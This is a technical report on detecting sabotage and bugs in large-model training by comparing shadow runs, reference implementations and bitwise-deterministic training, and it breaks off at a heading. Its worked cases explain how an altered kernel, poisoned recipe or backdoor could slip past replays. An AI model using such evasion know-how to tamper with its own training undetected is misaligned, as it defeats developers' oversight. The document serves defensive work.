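# Detecting tampering in AI training with shadow runs, independent reference implementations and bitwise-deterministic training

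## Why a training run is checked against another run

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. A run can occupy thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks, and the developer usually writes only part of the software. Other companies and open-source projects supply the rest: the framework, the numerical libraries, the compiler, the drivers, and many of the kernels, which are small programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or similar chip. Together with the network and the chips, these make up the training stack. If someone alters a borrowed part, or the part contains a mistake, the run can finish without reporting an error and still produce a different model from the one the developer intended.

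One way to check a training run is to repeat all or part of the computation and compare the two executions. Engineers already do this to find bugs, and it can also expose deliberate tampering. Ordinary GPU arithmetic complicates the comparison, because two untampered runs of the same recipe often produce numbers that differ in their last digits.

### One training step

A training run repeats one short procedure many thousands of times. Google's tutorial *Scale JAX training across multiple GPUs* covers the simplest version for several chips, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the weights. Each step goes as follows.

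1. The data loader selects a batch of training text and gives each GPU a different slice. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large-scale training, puts the usual batch for recent language models at 4 to 60 million tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one.
2. In the forward pass, each GPU runs its slice through the model's layers and obtains a prediction for every next token.
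3. The GPU scores those predictions against the real text. The score is the loss, a single number that falls as the predictions improve.
4. In the backward pass, the GPU works back through the layers and computes the gradient: for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A GPU without enough memory for its whole slice handles it in micro-batches and averages their gradients.
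5. The GPUs average their gradients with one another. An operation in which many chips combine or exchange data is a collective, and this particular one goes by the name of all-reduce.
6. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, updates the weights. Every copy receives the same averaged gradient, so every copy ends the step with the same new weights.

The next step starts from those weights. An error that reaches them therefore stays in the run, and every later step builds on it.

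### Borrowed parts and what the loss curve misses

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a fairly typical set of training components. OpenAI trained the larger of these two open-weight models in 2.1 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, using the PyTorch framework, kernels in the Triton language, and the FlashAttention algorithms for the attention layers. OpenAI developed Triton, but PyTorch, FlashAttention and the chips came from elsewhere. PyTorch in turn relies on NVIDIA's cuBLAS and CUTLASS libraries for its matrix multiplications, according to *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025). Developers also borrow software at the largest scale. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes a model with two trillion parameters running on 12,288 GPUs through Megatron-Core, NVIDIA's open-source training library.

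Attackers have compromised this kind of software. In October 2026 someone took over the code repositories of LiteLLM, an open-source tool popular with AI developers, using a key that its makers had accidentally exposed and never revoked. A doctored release stayed on the public Python package index for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). It stole credentials, and there is no report that it altered anyone's training, but an attacker could distribute a tampered numerical library the same way.

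A borrowed software component can also change a model's output without an attacker. InfoQ (2025) relayed Anthropic's account of a latent bug in XLA, a compiler for machine-learning code, that affected requests to the Claude Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks. That model was already serving users, who could complain about what they saw, but a training run has no users to report a problem.

The loss curve is a poor detector of faults in a training run. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for debugging training runs at ByteDance, reports that faults can enter at any layer of the stack and often begin in a single device or a handful of array elements. Developers mostly watch the loss and the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the gradient. Each condenses millions of operations into one number, so a local error hardly changes it. A faulty embedding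 kernel in one ByteDance run first shifted the loss by about 0.00001, on a curve between 4 and 5. The loss also varies from step to step in a healthy run, because every batch contains different text, some of it harder to predict.

Sabotage can be harder to detect than a bug, because a saboteur can choose a change that leaves the average unchanged. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and the model may behave normally on all other inputs. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), an account of a training run that outsiders can audit, cites evidence that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor.

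The developer also cannot check the finished weights against a correct answer, because nobody knows what the weights should be until some run has produced them. The developer can only compare them, weight for weight, with the result of another execution of the same computation.

### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store most of the numbers in a model in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. After each addition, the hardware rounds the result to fit. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a guide by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the effect with a toy format that keeps three significant decimal digits. One example in such a format is the sum of a = 1230, b = 4 and c = 4.

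- (a + b) + c: 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding the second 4 gives 1234 again, which again rounds to 1230.
- a + (b + c): 4 + 4 = 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

The true sum is 1238. In the first order, rounding discards each 4 as it is added, while in the second, the two 4s are added together first and their sum is large enough to affect the rounded result. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the way the numbers are grouped can change the result.

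Real formats keep more digits but have the same defect. In ordinary Python arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1. Thinking Machines also took eight numbers whose true sum is zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001 and 0.0000000001, with their negatives), added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, none further from zero than 10⁻¹⁶. These differences occur even when the hardware works correctly. An NVIDIA white paper gives an example of three numbers in the common 32-bit format whose sum is close to 11. The two groupings give answers that differ in the last binary digit, roughly one part in ten million, and both comply fully with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

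Rounding interferes with a comparison because machines do not all add numbers in the same order. Matrix multiplication, normalization and the averaging of gradients consist largely of long sums. Combining many numbers into one like this is called a reduction. A simple program adds four products one after another, as ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄. Parallel hardware adds them in pairs, as (p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄), which is faster but changes the grouping.

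Several things determine the grouping on a real chip. Some kernels use atomic additions, in which each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which cores finish first. Libraries such as cuBLAS have many kernels for the same multiplication and choose among them by the shape of the data and the type of chip. Frameworks may autotune, or select an algorithm automatically, and the choice can differ from run to run. A GPU with more or larger compute units divides the same work differently, which *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) gives as a reason why an auditor on one GPU model fails to match a trainer on another.

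A GPU can run computations in parallel and still produce identical results every time. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same bits each time, because the kernel adds numbers in a fixed order regardless of when its threads finish. Results can vary when a kernel uses atomic additions, which are performed in whatever order the threads reach them. The forward pass of a language model typically has none. Training is harder to make deterministic because the backward pass of FlashAttention is one of the few common operations that become noticeably slower without atomic additions.

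A difference in the last digit enters the gradient, and the optimizer carries it into the weights. The next training step starts from slightly different weights, computes slightly different gradients, and adds rounding differences of its own. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes deep learning as sometimes extremely sensitive to such effects. Donaghy and colleagues argue that publishing a model's data, code and recipe therefore does not let anyone verify its weights, because someone who follows the recipe faithfully still ends up with slightly different ones.

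A mismatch between two runs is therefore weak evidence of tampering on its own. The developer can remove the harmless differences, so that any remaining mismatch calls for an explanation. Alternatively, the developer can measure how large those differences normally are and set a tolerance, the largest numerical difference that the comparison accepts as harmless. Removing the differences is not always possible, but it gives a much more sensitive test, because a tolerance wide enough for honest rounding also leaves room for a small dishonest change.

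### Three levels of sameness

People use the word "deterministic" loosely for properties that differ a good deal in strength.

A computation is run-to-run deterministic if it produces identical bits every time it runs on the same type of machine, with the same software and the same division of work among chips. One of NVIDIA's basic GPU libraries computes sums this way by default. It adds numbers along a fixed tree, first within each thread, then within groups of threads, then across the chip, so the timing of the threads doesn't affect the total. The guarantee does not hold across different GPU models or kernel launch settings.

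A computation is batch-invariant if it gives identical bits for an input whatever else is in the batch. Mathematically, matrix multiplication has this property because each row of the product is independent of the other rows, but on GPUs it often fails. Thinking Machines multiplied a single row by a large matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The results differed by as much as 1,669, in a test whose large positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The discrepancy was the same each time the script ran, so the operation was deterministic from run to run but not batch-invariant. The results differed because a kernel with few rows splits each sum across several cores to keep them busy, which is unnecessary when there are many rows. This matters in training whenever a second run spreads the batch over a different number of GPUs, because each kernel may then process a different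 number of examples at once.

A computation is reproducible across hardware if it gives identical bits on different kinds of chip. This is stronger than run-to-run determinism and much rarer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that libraries typically guarantee repeatability on a single device, but not that two GPU architectures will use the same kernel. Even if two chips add numbers in the same order, one may multiply and add in a single instruction that rounds once, while the other rounds twice. NVIDIA's strictest setting for sums covers different GPUs running NVIDIA's own software, whereas Donaghy and colleagues built operations that give identical bits across NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors.

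### Forms of comparison

In this report, a shadow run is a second execution of all or part of a training run, made for comparison. The term has no settled definition. The documentation of FrankenTUI, a software toolkit, uses it for a test that runs an old and a new version of a program from the same random seed and reports "match" or "diverged". In Wallaroo's *Shadow Deployment Tutorial*, a shadow model receives the same requests as a model already in service, but the system returns only the live model's answer as the main result and stores the shadow model's answer separately.

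One kind of shadow run is the replay, in which the developer restarts from a checkpoint and repeats chosen steps on the same data. A checkpoint is the saved state from which training can resume (weights, optimizer state, random-number state and position in the data). ByteDance already uses replays to find GPUs with silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware returns wrong results without raising an error. Its tool repeats the exact workload and input that triggered a failure, and *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that it mitigated 40 such incidents in production. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) applies repeated execution to deliberate tampering, where a hired trainer may have planted a backdoor.

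Another kind of comparison is the mirrored small run, in which the developer trains a smaller model, or follows a shorter schedule, with the same recipe, once on the suspect stack and once on a trusted one. This takes far less compute than repeating the real run, and the two stacks need not agree bit for bit. It provides evidence about the stack at small scale but no direct evidence about the large model's weights.

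Both kinds need something trustworthy to compare against. An independent reference implementation is a second implementation of the same training computation that shares as little code as possible with the first, and ideally as little hardware. Debugging already uses a loose version of this approach. Zhou and colleagues report that developers compare a suspect run with one that uses an older release, an alternative kernel or another framework.

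When a training run is checked against a second run, having few components in common matters more than how exactly the results agree. For example, an attacker might alter a kernel so that it slightly changes the gradient whenever a certain rare token appears. A replay that loads the same kernel will make the same change at the same step, so the results will match bit for bit. A replay that uses a kernel from a different source, with rounding controlled, will produce a mismatch at the first batch that contains the token.

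## Which tampering each kind of comparison can reveal

Comparing a training run with a second execution can reveal tampering only in something that the two do not share. For instance, a deterministic replay on the same tampered stack reproduces the tampering bit for bit, so the results match.

Two runs of the same stack still differ slightly in thread timing and often use different individual chips, so a plain replay can expose a fault that depends on either. Zhou and colleagues list twenty production failures at ByteDance, and in nine of them engineers compared the suspect run with a replay on the same stack. The causes were kernels with timing errors, kernels that added numbers in no fixed order, a network layout that changed the order of a sum across chips, and faulty chips.

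In the other eleven cases the engineers deliberately changed something. Five times they switched off or swapped a single feature, twice they went back to the last stable version of the code, and four times they used a different training stack, with more than 10,000 lines of code between the two. A replay would have repeated many of these faults exactly, including one stack's failure to set the entry for the padding token (filler that brings texts to equal length) to zero. The faults were all accidents, and the list records which reference the engineers chose, without testing whether another would have worked. Still, an alteration planted in a library resembles the padding mistake, because every run that loads the library repeats it.

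### Six references and what each one replaces

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the factors that together determine a trained model: the training code, the data, settings such as the learning rate, the random numbers, the software tools and the hardware. Each kind of reference run keeps some of these and replaces others.

- A same-stack replay keeps all the software and the type of machine. Only the individual machines change.
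- An older release replaces a borrowed package with a version from before the suspected change.
- A build from reviewed source replaces downloaded packages with programs that the developer compiles, on a separate trusted machine, from source code that people have read.
- A second framework replaces the framework, for example PyTorch with Google's JAX, and keeps the chips.
- Second hardware means another maker's chips, with that maker's compiler, driver and kernels. The framework stays.
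- In a mirrored small run, the trusted half of the pair uses a different framework and different chips, but the model is small.

The table shows which alterations each reference can reveal, assuming the developer has rounding differences under control. "Partly" means the answer depends on where the alteration is or how the developer sets up the comparison.

| What someone altered | Same-stack replay | Older release | Build from reviewed source | Second framework | Second hardware | Mirrored small run |
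|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data order or seed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Framework code | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Kernel binary | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Compiler, driver or chip | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| One machine, during the run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recipe | No | No | No | No | No | No |

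**Data order or seed.** In this case, the run used a different data order or seed from the one in the recipe. A replay that recomputes the order from the recipe will differ from the run at the first wrong batch, but one that takes the order from the run's checkpoint will repeat the alteration, because the checkpoint stores the random-number state and the position in the data. This is true whatever software the replay uses, so all five full-size replays give the same result. A replay in a second framework can also repeat the alteration through its inputs. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting two programs from the same captured inputs when they prepare data differently, but inputs captured from the suspect run will be in the altered order. An altered seed for the starting weights takes effect before the first checkpoint, so the developer can find it only by replaying from the beginning. A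 mirrored small run has its own data order, so it provides no evidence about the large run's.

**Framework code.** A same-stack replay loads the altered code again. An older release helps only if it predates the alteration, and the developer may not know when the alteration was made. Zhou and colleagues traced one fault to a PyTorch kernel that had contained the error for seven years, so going back a few versions would not have removed it. A build from reviewed source excludes anything an attacker added only to the downloadable package, and anything the reviewers noticed in the source. A second framework has its own code, although separately written programs sometimes contain the same mistake. Second hardware still runs most of the original framework and avoids only the code specific to the original chip. In a mirrored small run, the trusted half lacks the altered code, but the developer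 finds a difference only if the alteration has a measurable effect in a small model.

**Kernel binary.** A binary is the compiled file that the chip executes, and a same-stack replay uses the same file. An older release of the framework may also use it if the kernels come in a separate package, so the developer has to roll back that package too. Compiling from source replaces the file where the source is public, as it is for FlashAttention, but NVIDIA supplies cuBLAS only in compiled form. A second framework on the same chip often calls the same vendor library. Another maker's chip can't execute the altered file, so second hardware always replaces it. The mirrored small run has the same limits as for framework code.

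**Compiler, driver or chip.** A same-stack replay uses the same compiler, driver and chip as the original run, so tampering in any of them can affect both runs. The developer can replay with an older compiler or driver, but this doesn't remove an alteration in the chip's design. An altered compiler can change a program even when the source code is clean, so the trusted build machine needs a compiler obtained independently. The program it builds still runs on the same driver and chip. A second framework may bring its own compiler, but it also runs on that driver and chip. Second hardware replaces all three. A mirrored small run also replaces all three in its trusted half, but only at small scale.

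**One machine, during the run.** Suppose one machine out of a thousand starts returning wrong results at some step. Any full-size replay of that step on other machines gives the right results, whatever software it uses. To detect the fault, the developer must compare the replay with values saved from the original run. A developer who replays only a sample of steps may miss a brief change. Looking for the fault in the replay itself can fail. In one ByteDance incident, a fault appeared in a run on 1,024 machines, but a replay on 512 ran cleanly because it happened to leave out the faulty machine. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a clean replay on fewer machines does not prove that a fault is absent. A mirrored small run is a separate run on a few machines, so it can't reveal a fault in one machine of the original run.

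If someone alters the training recipe before either run reads it, both runs follow the altered version and every comparison between them matches. If the developer has kept an approved copy of the recipe, comparing it with the file the runs used is enough to reveal the change, and takes much less compute than training.

### A worked case: one scaled gradient

Suppose a developer installs an update to a kernel library partway through a run. In the new version, the kernel that computes the gradient for one layer multiplies its result by 1.001. For one weight in that layer, the correct gradient is 0.2, but the altered kernel returns 0.2002. The optimizer subtracts the gradient times the learning rate of 0.01, so the weight moves by 0.002002 instead of 0.002, and the loss curve looks normal.

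The developer restarts from a checkpoint saved just before the update and repeats the next ten steps.

A replay on the same stack loads the updated library and computes 0.2002 again. Every bit matches, but this shows the developer only that the stack is repeatable.

With the previous version of the library, the replay gives 0.2, and the mismatch appears at the first gradient the kernel computes. The update may also contain legitimate improvements that add numbers in a different order, which can change other values. Those differences would be irregular and tiny, perhaps around one part in a million, whereas every gradient in this layer is too large by one part in a thousand.

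The developer gets clearer evidence by building the new version from its published source and comparing the result with the downloadable file. If the attacker altered only that file, a legitimate change between versions cannot explain the mismatch, because both copies should be the same program.

The second framework reveals the mismatch if it computes this gradient with its own kernel. If it calls the same library, both runs produce 0.2002. The altered file cannot run on another manufacturer's chip, so a replay there gives 0.2, within rounding error.

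A mirrored small run is less reliable here. Libraries choose kernels partly by the shape of the data, so the smaller layer may never use the altered kernel. If it does, the developer can find the factor of 1.001 by comparing gradients at the first step, when both small models still have identical weights. Comparing only the final losses would probably miss it.

Now suppose the attacker edits the recipe instead of the library, raising the learning rate for this one layer from 0.01 to 0.01001. The weight again moves by 0.01001 × 0.2 = 0.002002. This time every reference also uses the edited recipe and moves the weight by the same amount, so none of the six comparisons reveals the tampering.

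### Documented interference

At least one company, ByteDance, has fired someone for interfering with a training run. It confirmed the dismissal in October 2024 (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*, the company said that it had fired the intern, who worked on its advertising technology team, in August, and that the interference had not affected its commercial operations or large language models. It denied reports of more than $10 million in damage and of disruption to a training system with thousands of GPUs.

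Reports of what the intern did rest on allegations. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* describes a recording, posted on an anonymous GitHub page, in which the intern allegedly admitted to uploading "malicious code". ByteDance later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance claims that the intern tampered with the code of an internal research project in June and July 2024 because they were dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024), which relied on a Chinese state-owned newspaper for the details, reports that ByteDance declined to comment on the suit.

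If the claims are right, the alteration was in the project's own code. A replay from the same code would have repeated the alteration, but a copy of the code saved in May would have been a usable reference.

Outsiders have tampered with packages that developers download. PyTorch Lightning, an add-on that organizes PyTorch training code, has more than 11 million downloads a month. On 30 April 2026, someone published two doctored versions on the public Python package index, which quarantined them within hours. The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), confirms that these versions contained malicious code consistent with credential theft.

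The attacker who compromised the Lightning package did not touch its numerical code. In *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, Costa compared the doctored version with the last clean one, file by file. The attack changed four files. Another 28 files differed, including some internal parts of the framework, but those changes came from three months of legitimate development. A training run on the doctored version should therefore have produced correct gradients, and no comparison of runs would have revealed the theft. But the malicious code started whenever a program loaded the package, so the attacker could have used the same access to alter the arithmetic.

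The case also supports building from source. Neither doctored version had a matching release on the project's GitHub, and the attacker built them on a different machine from the one that made the legitimate release. A developer who compiled the published source would not have received the malicious files. Costa lists seven such compromises between 19 March and 30 April 2026, including an earlier one of LiteLLM on 24 March. Costa reports that the attackers left no changes of their own in any project's main source code.

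Published source code protects users only if somebody can check that the downloaded program was built from it. Hatta describes an established way to check this, the reproducible build, in which anyone using the same source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Debian, Tails and NixOS have put substantial work into making their software reproducible. If a package builds reproducibly, a developer can detect an altered binary before training starts by comparing it with one built from the published source.

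### Blind spots and the available replies

**Shared components.** Any two executions share some components, and an attacker who controls those components can change both results in the same way. Attackers have aimed for this outside AI. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes sabotage software, with core components dating from 2005, that altered the results of high-precision calculation programs. The software also spread from machine to machine, and SentinelLABS concludes that its makers wanted a whole facility to get equivalent wrong answers. A scientist there who repeated a calculation on a neighbouring machine could have got the same wrong answer.

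The developer can respond by listing the components that each run loads and using more than one reference. With two references, a fault can escape both comparisons through sharing alone only if it is in a component common to all three runs. For example, a second framework on the original chips leaves the driver and the chip unchecked, and the original framework on another maker's chips leaves the framework unchecked. Using both references checks all three components, leaving mainly the recipe, the data and any smaller libraries that all three runs load. Two cheap references that share different components with the original run can therefore be more useful than one expensive reference.

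A shadow run will not reveal an alteration that acts only under conditions the run never meets. *Fast16*, a later analysis of the sabotage software from 2005, found that the software acted only in the simulations it targeted. Tests that use made-up inputs or a much smaller model are the most likely to miss such an alteration.

The best available response is to repeat steps of the real run at full size, from its own checkpoints and on its own data, so that the reference meets the same conditions as far as possible. The developer should keep the conditions the same and change the components. A same-stack replay changes neither, and a mirrored small run changes both. A full-size replay on a different stack comes closest, but it can't reproduce the conditions that depend on the original hardware.

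**A poisoned recipe or dataset.** Comparing executions is an audit of procedure. According to Hatta, such an audit verifies that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs, not that the inputs are harmless. The comparison can also start later in the pipeline than the developer expects. In one open-source case that Zhou and colleagues examined, a new version of a library prepared the model's inputs incorrectly. Their tool could start comparing only inside the model, after the error had occurred, so it reported a difference without locating the cause.

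Detecting tampering with the recipe or the data requires other kinds of check. People can review the recipe, and the developer can record fingerprints of the approved recipe and dataset and confirm that the run used exactly those files. The developer can also look for the harm directly by searching the data for planted examples and testing the finished model. A replay still helps to narrow the search. If the model misbehaves even though a full replay with different software and chips matched the original, the developer should look first at the recipe and the data.

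## Making one training stack repeat a run bit for bit

The result of a same-stack replay is clear only if the stack produces the same bits every time when nothing has changed. Rounding then cannot explain a mismatch, so the developer can look for a faulty machine, interference or a changed setting. Repeatability also makes the other comparisons easier to interpret, because the developer can swap one library and attribute any change in the bits to that swap.

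Fixing the random seed is not enough to make a run repeat exactly. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that, for language models with one-bit weights, the loss still differed by up to about 0.02 nats (the usual unit for a language model's loss) between repeated runs of one configuration, even though every run had a seed and used its random numbers in a documented order. The faulty ByteDance kernel described earlier initially changed the loss by about 0.00001. The two figures come from different models, but noise of 0.02 would hide a change 2,000 times smaller.

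*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports the same problem in a rebuild of a 150-million-parameter model released by the research institute Ai2. The rebuild used exactly the same starting weights and data order, but it still differed from Ai2's run by more than the paper's 1% tolerance. A repeat of the rebuild, trained for 7,500 steps with the same seed, code and settings, differed from the first by 1.12 on the paper's measure, while the first differed from Ai2's run by 1.15. Ordinary variation between runs can therefore account for the gap.

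A developer who wants a bit-for-bit replay has to turn on deterministic mode before training starts. In the small fine-tuning experiments of *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), the framework's deterministic mode made runs repeat exactly with no added overhead. But those runs diverged from runs on the default kernels within the first few steps, because the two modes add numbers differently. Turning the mode on only for the replay therefore wouldn't reproduce a run trained on the default kernels. Since the original run needs the mode too, any slowdown applies to the whole training run.

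### The procedure

AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's Primus training software, gives an example configuration. Setting `PRIMUS_DETERMINISTIC=1` before launch handles much of steps 3 to 5 below, and the developer has to do the rest.

1. **Pin the software image.** Use the same container image (a packaged copy of the framework and libraries), the same driver and the same version of the training code. A different version may use other kernels and add numbers in another order. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) offers no guarantee of identical results across releases, individual code changes or platforms. The driver needs its own check because it belongs to the host machine. All 437 records in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* had the same code version and software fingerprint, yet the driver varied between machines. The researchers knew this because each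 run read its driver version from the machine and recorded it.

2. **Fix the seeds and the data order.** Otherwise the two runs start from different weights or read different batches, and they diverge at the first step. Python, the numerical library NumPy and PyTorch have separate random-number generators, and so do the worker processes that load data. Primus sets the main ones from a single seed when it trains through Megatron. Randomness can also enter in less obvious places. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, rounds some gradients up or down at random before sending them between chips, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so an exact replay needs the same random numbers there too. Some data loaders, such as the one in PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026), keep the overall batch the same even when the number of GPUs changes.

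3. **Forbid atomic additions.** Otherwise the gradients vary from run to run. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, repeated one attention gradient calculation ten times with atomic additions. The largest deviation averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005, depending on the type of attention, and with a fixed order it was zero.

4. **Switch off autotuning.** An autotuner times several kernels and keeps the fastest. If one takes 1.00 milliseconds and another 1.01, a brief delay can change the winner, even on the same machine, as PyTorch warns.

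5. **Pin the collective algorithm and the topology.** Suppose four GPUs hold the values 1230, 4, 4 and 4, and the number format keeps three digits, as in the earlier example. In a ring, each GPU adds its value to a running total and passes it on. Every addition of 4 rounds away, and the answer is 1230. In a tree, pairs add first: 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, 4 + 4 = 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. Primus always uses the ring, but the developer must also keep the same number of chips, the same division of work and the same position for each machine, because a different network layout can change the order around the ring. Huawei has a switch for deterministic collectives on its own AI chips, and it is off by default. Ordinary processors have a similar restriction. Intel's oneMKL library repeats its bits only while the program, the processor instructions it uses and the number of threads stay the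 same, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

6. **Save the full checkpoint state.** The weights alone are not enough. Suppose the optimizer keeps a running value equal to 0.9 times its old value plus the new gradient. If the old value was 1.0 and the new gradient is 0.2, the result is 1.1, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the weight moves by 0.011. If the checkpoint lacks the old value, the weight moves by only 0.002. A missing random-number state or data position also sends the replay off course. The training settings belong with the checkpoint as well. The checkpoints for the 150-million-parameter model came without them, and the researchers had to recover them from Ai2's scripts.

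7. **Run twice and compare bits.** Start two runs from the same checkpoint, on different individual machines if possible. After 20 steps, compare fingerprints (short values computed from large arrays) of the weights and the optimizer state. Then run 10 steps, save, reload and run 10 more. If the result differs from the uninterrupted 20 steps, something is missing from the checkpoint. The test should use the real layer sizes and text lengths, because a nondeterministic kernel can match by luck. Achanta (2026), in *FoldAttention*, found that ordinary attention kernels repeated their bits on up to 8% of the input shapes tested.

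The table shows what AMD's deterministic mode changes and what the developer gives up. AMD does not put percentages on the costs.

| Setting | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `NCCL_ALGO=Ring` | Chips always combine gradients in a ring | Loses faster methods suited to the network |
| `ROCBLAS_DEFAULT_ATOMICS_MODE=0` | AMD's matrix library makes no atomic additions | Slower matrix multiplication |
| `NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO=0` | Transformer Engine, a library of model layers, uses only deterministic kernels | Often slower kernels |
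| `TORCH_COMPILE_DISABLE=1` | PyTorch's compiler stays off, which avoids timing errors in compiled code | Loses the compiler's speed-ups |
| `PRIMUS_TURBO_AUTO_TUNE=0`, with tuning of AMD's hipBLASLt matrix library also off | The choice of kernel stays the same | Loses tuned kernels |

The developer must also set `deterministic_mode: true` in the Megatron configuration. Primus then will not start if the required variables are missing, which catches a setting lost between the developer's terminal and the training machines.

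### Kernels that the switches miss

These settings do not affect every kernel. Primus can train DeepSeek-V4 using Triton kernels written for that model, each with its own switch that is on by default. All of these kernels still run when a developer turns on both deterministic modes.

AMD tested an eight-layer version of the model on its MI355X chips with made-up data, comparing the printed losses from two runs. The code for hyper-connections, which are additional paths that carry information between this model's layers, broke repeatability in the backward pass only. So did attention, because its faster versions add gradients atomically. A difference in the backward pass cannot affect the loss until the next step, so comparing losses after one step would have missed both problems. Comparing weights is a stricter test, because two slightly different models can have the same printed loss.

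AMD's other custom kernels each gave exactly the same results on repeated runs when enabled one at a time, but AMD did not test them in combination, so its recommended configuration turns them all off. AMD also keeps a list of these kernels, and an automated test fails if someone adds a new one without listing it.

AMD describes the resulting configuration as "a correctness harness, not a training recipe" because it works only on short texts. It replaces the fast attention kernels with a simple version that stores a score for every pair of tokens. With 64 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) and two bytes per score, a text of 4,096 tokens needs about 2.1 gigabytes of memory in a single layer. A text eight times as long needs 64 times as much, about 137 gigabytes.

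The harness is also limited for detecting tampering because it runs different kernels from the production run. Its results won't match the production run's bit for bit, and altering a kernel that the harness disables won't affect its results. A developer can use the harness to establish a repeatable baseline and then enable the fast kernels one by one, but replaying the production run exactly requires deterministic versions of the kernels it used.

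### PyTorch and Megatron Core

Zhou and colleagues, who built ByteDance's debugging system, describe determinism controls as scattered and used ad hoc. In PyTorch and Megatron Core, for example, a developer may need several of them at once.

PyTorch's switch applies to individual operations. According to PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, the switch replaces some of them with deterministic versions, including a common one that adds values into chosen positions of an array. If an operation on PyTorch's list has no deterministic version, such as a running total of floating-point numbers on a GPU, the program stops with an error. The switch also stops PyTorch's compiler from choosing kernels by timing them, so PyTorch can keep its compiler on, whereas AMD turns it off.

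PyTorch also has a warn-only mode, which lets the program continue instead of stopping with an error. In this mode, PyTorch's fast attention kernels print one warning and then use their ordinary nondeterministic backward pass. A developer who chooses this mode to keep a long run from crashing may later mistake the resulting noise for tampering. A custom kernel that PyTorch doesn't know about can cause the same confusion without any warning.

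Megatron's deterministic mode applies to the configuration of the whole run. NVIDIA's *bridge.recipes.utils.determinism_utils* describes a function that sets the model options this mode needs in Megatron Bridge, a companion library. The function also turns off a feature that overlaps communication with computation when several chips share one layer, because that feature uses nondeterministic collectives. A separate check enforces these options when training starts.

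The developer still has to set three environment variables unless NVIDIA's launcher sets them. Two are the ring and Transformer Engine settings that AMD uses. The third, `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8`, fixes the scratch memory available to NVIDIA's matrix library, because differences in that memory can otherwise affect how the library multiplies matrices.

In Megatron, developers configure attention separately, and NVIDIA's function does not change it. PyTorch's strict mode switches two of the built-in fast attention kernels to a deterministic backward pass and disables a third, from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. One recipe in vLLM's *Reproducibility* is to uninstall FlashAttention-3, then train a half-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with Megatron's deterministic mode and the same three variables.

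### Why the attention backward pass costs the most

Most operations in a language model can be made deterministic with little loss of speed. This is true even of matrix multiplication because, as Qiang and colleagues note, large training batches normally keep the chip busy without splitting long sums. The backward pass of attention slows down more because many parts of the chip have to add into the same result.

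In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The model compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens, and the resulting scores determine how much of each token's value goes into the output. In the backward pass, FlashAttention divides the keys and values into blocks and gives each block to a different processor on the GPU. Each processor can work out the gradients for its own keys and values without the others. But the gradient for a query is a sum over all the keys it was compared with, so every processor that holds any of those keys contributes to it.

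By default these additions are atomic, so no processor waits its turn. In deterministic mode, the processors add in a set order, so processor 3 has to wait if it finishes before processor 2. Qiang and colleagues measured a throughput loss of up to 37.9% in FlashAttention-3's backward pass, so the same work can take about 1.6 times as long.

### DASH

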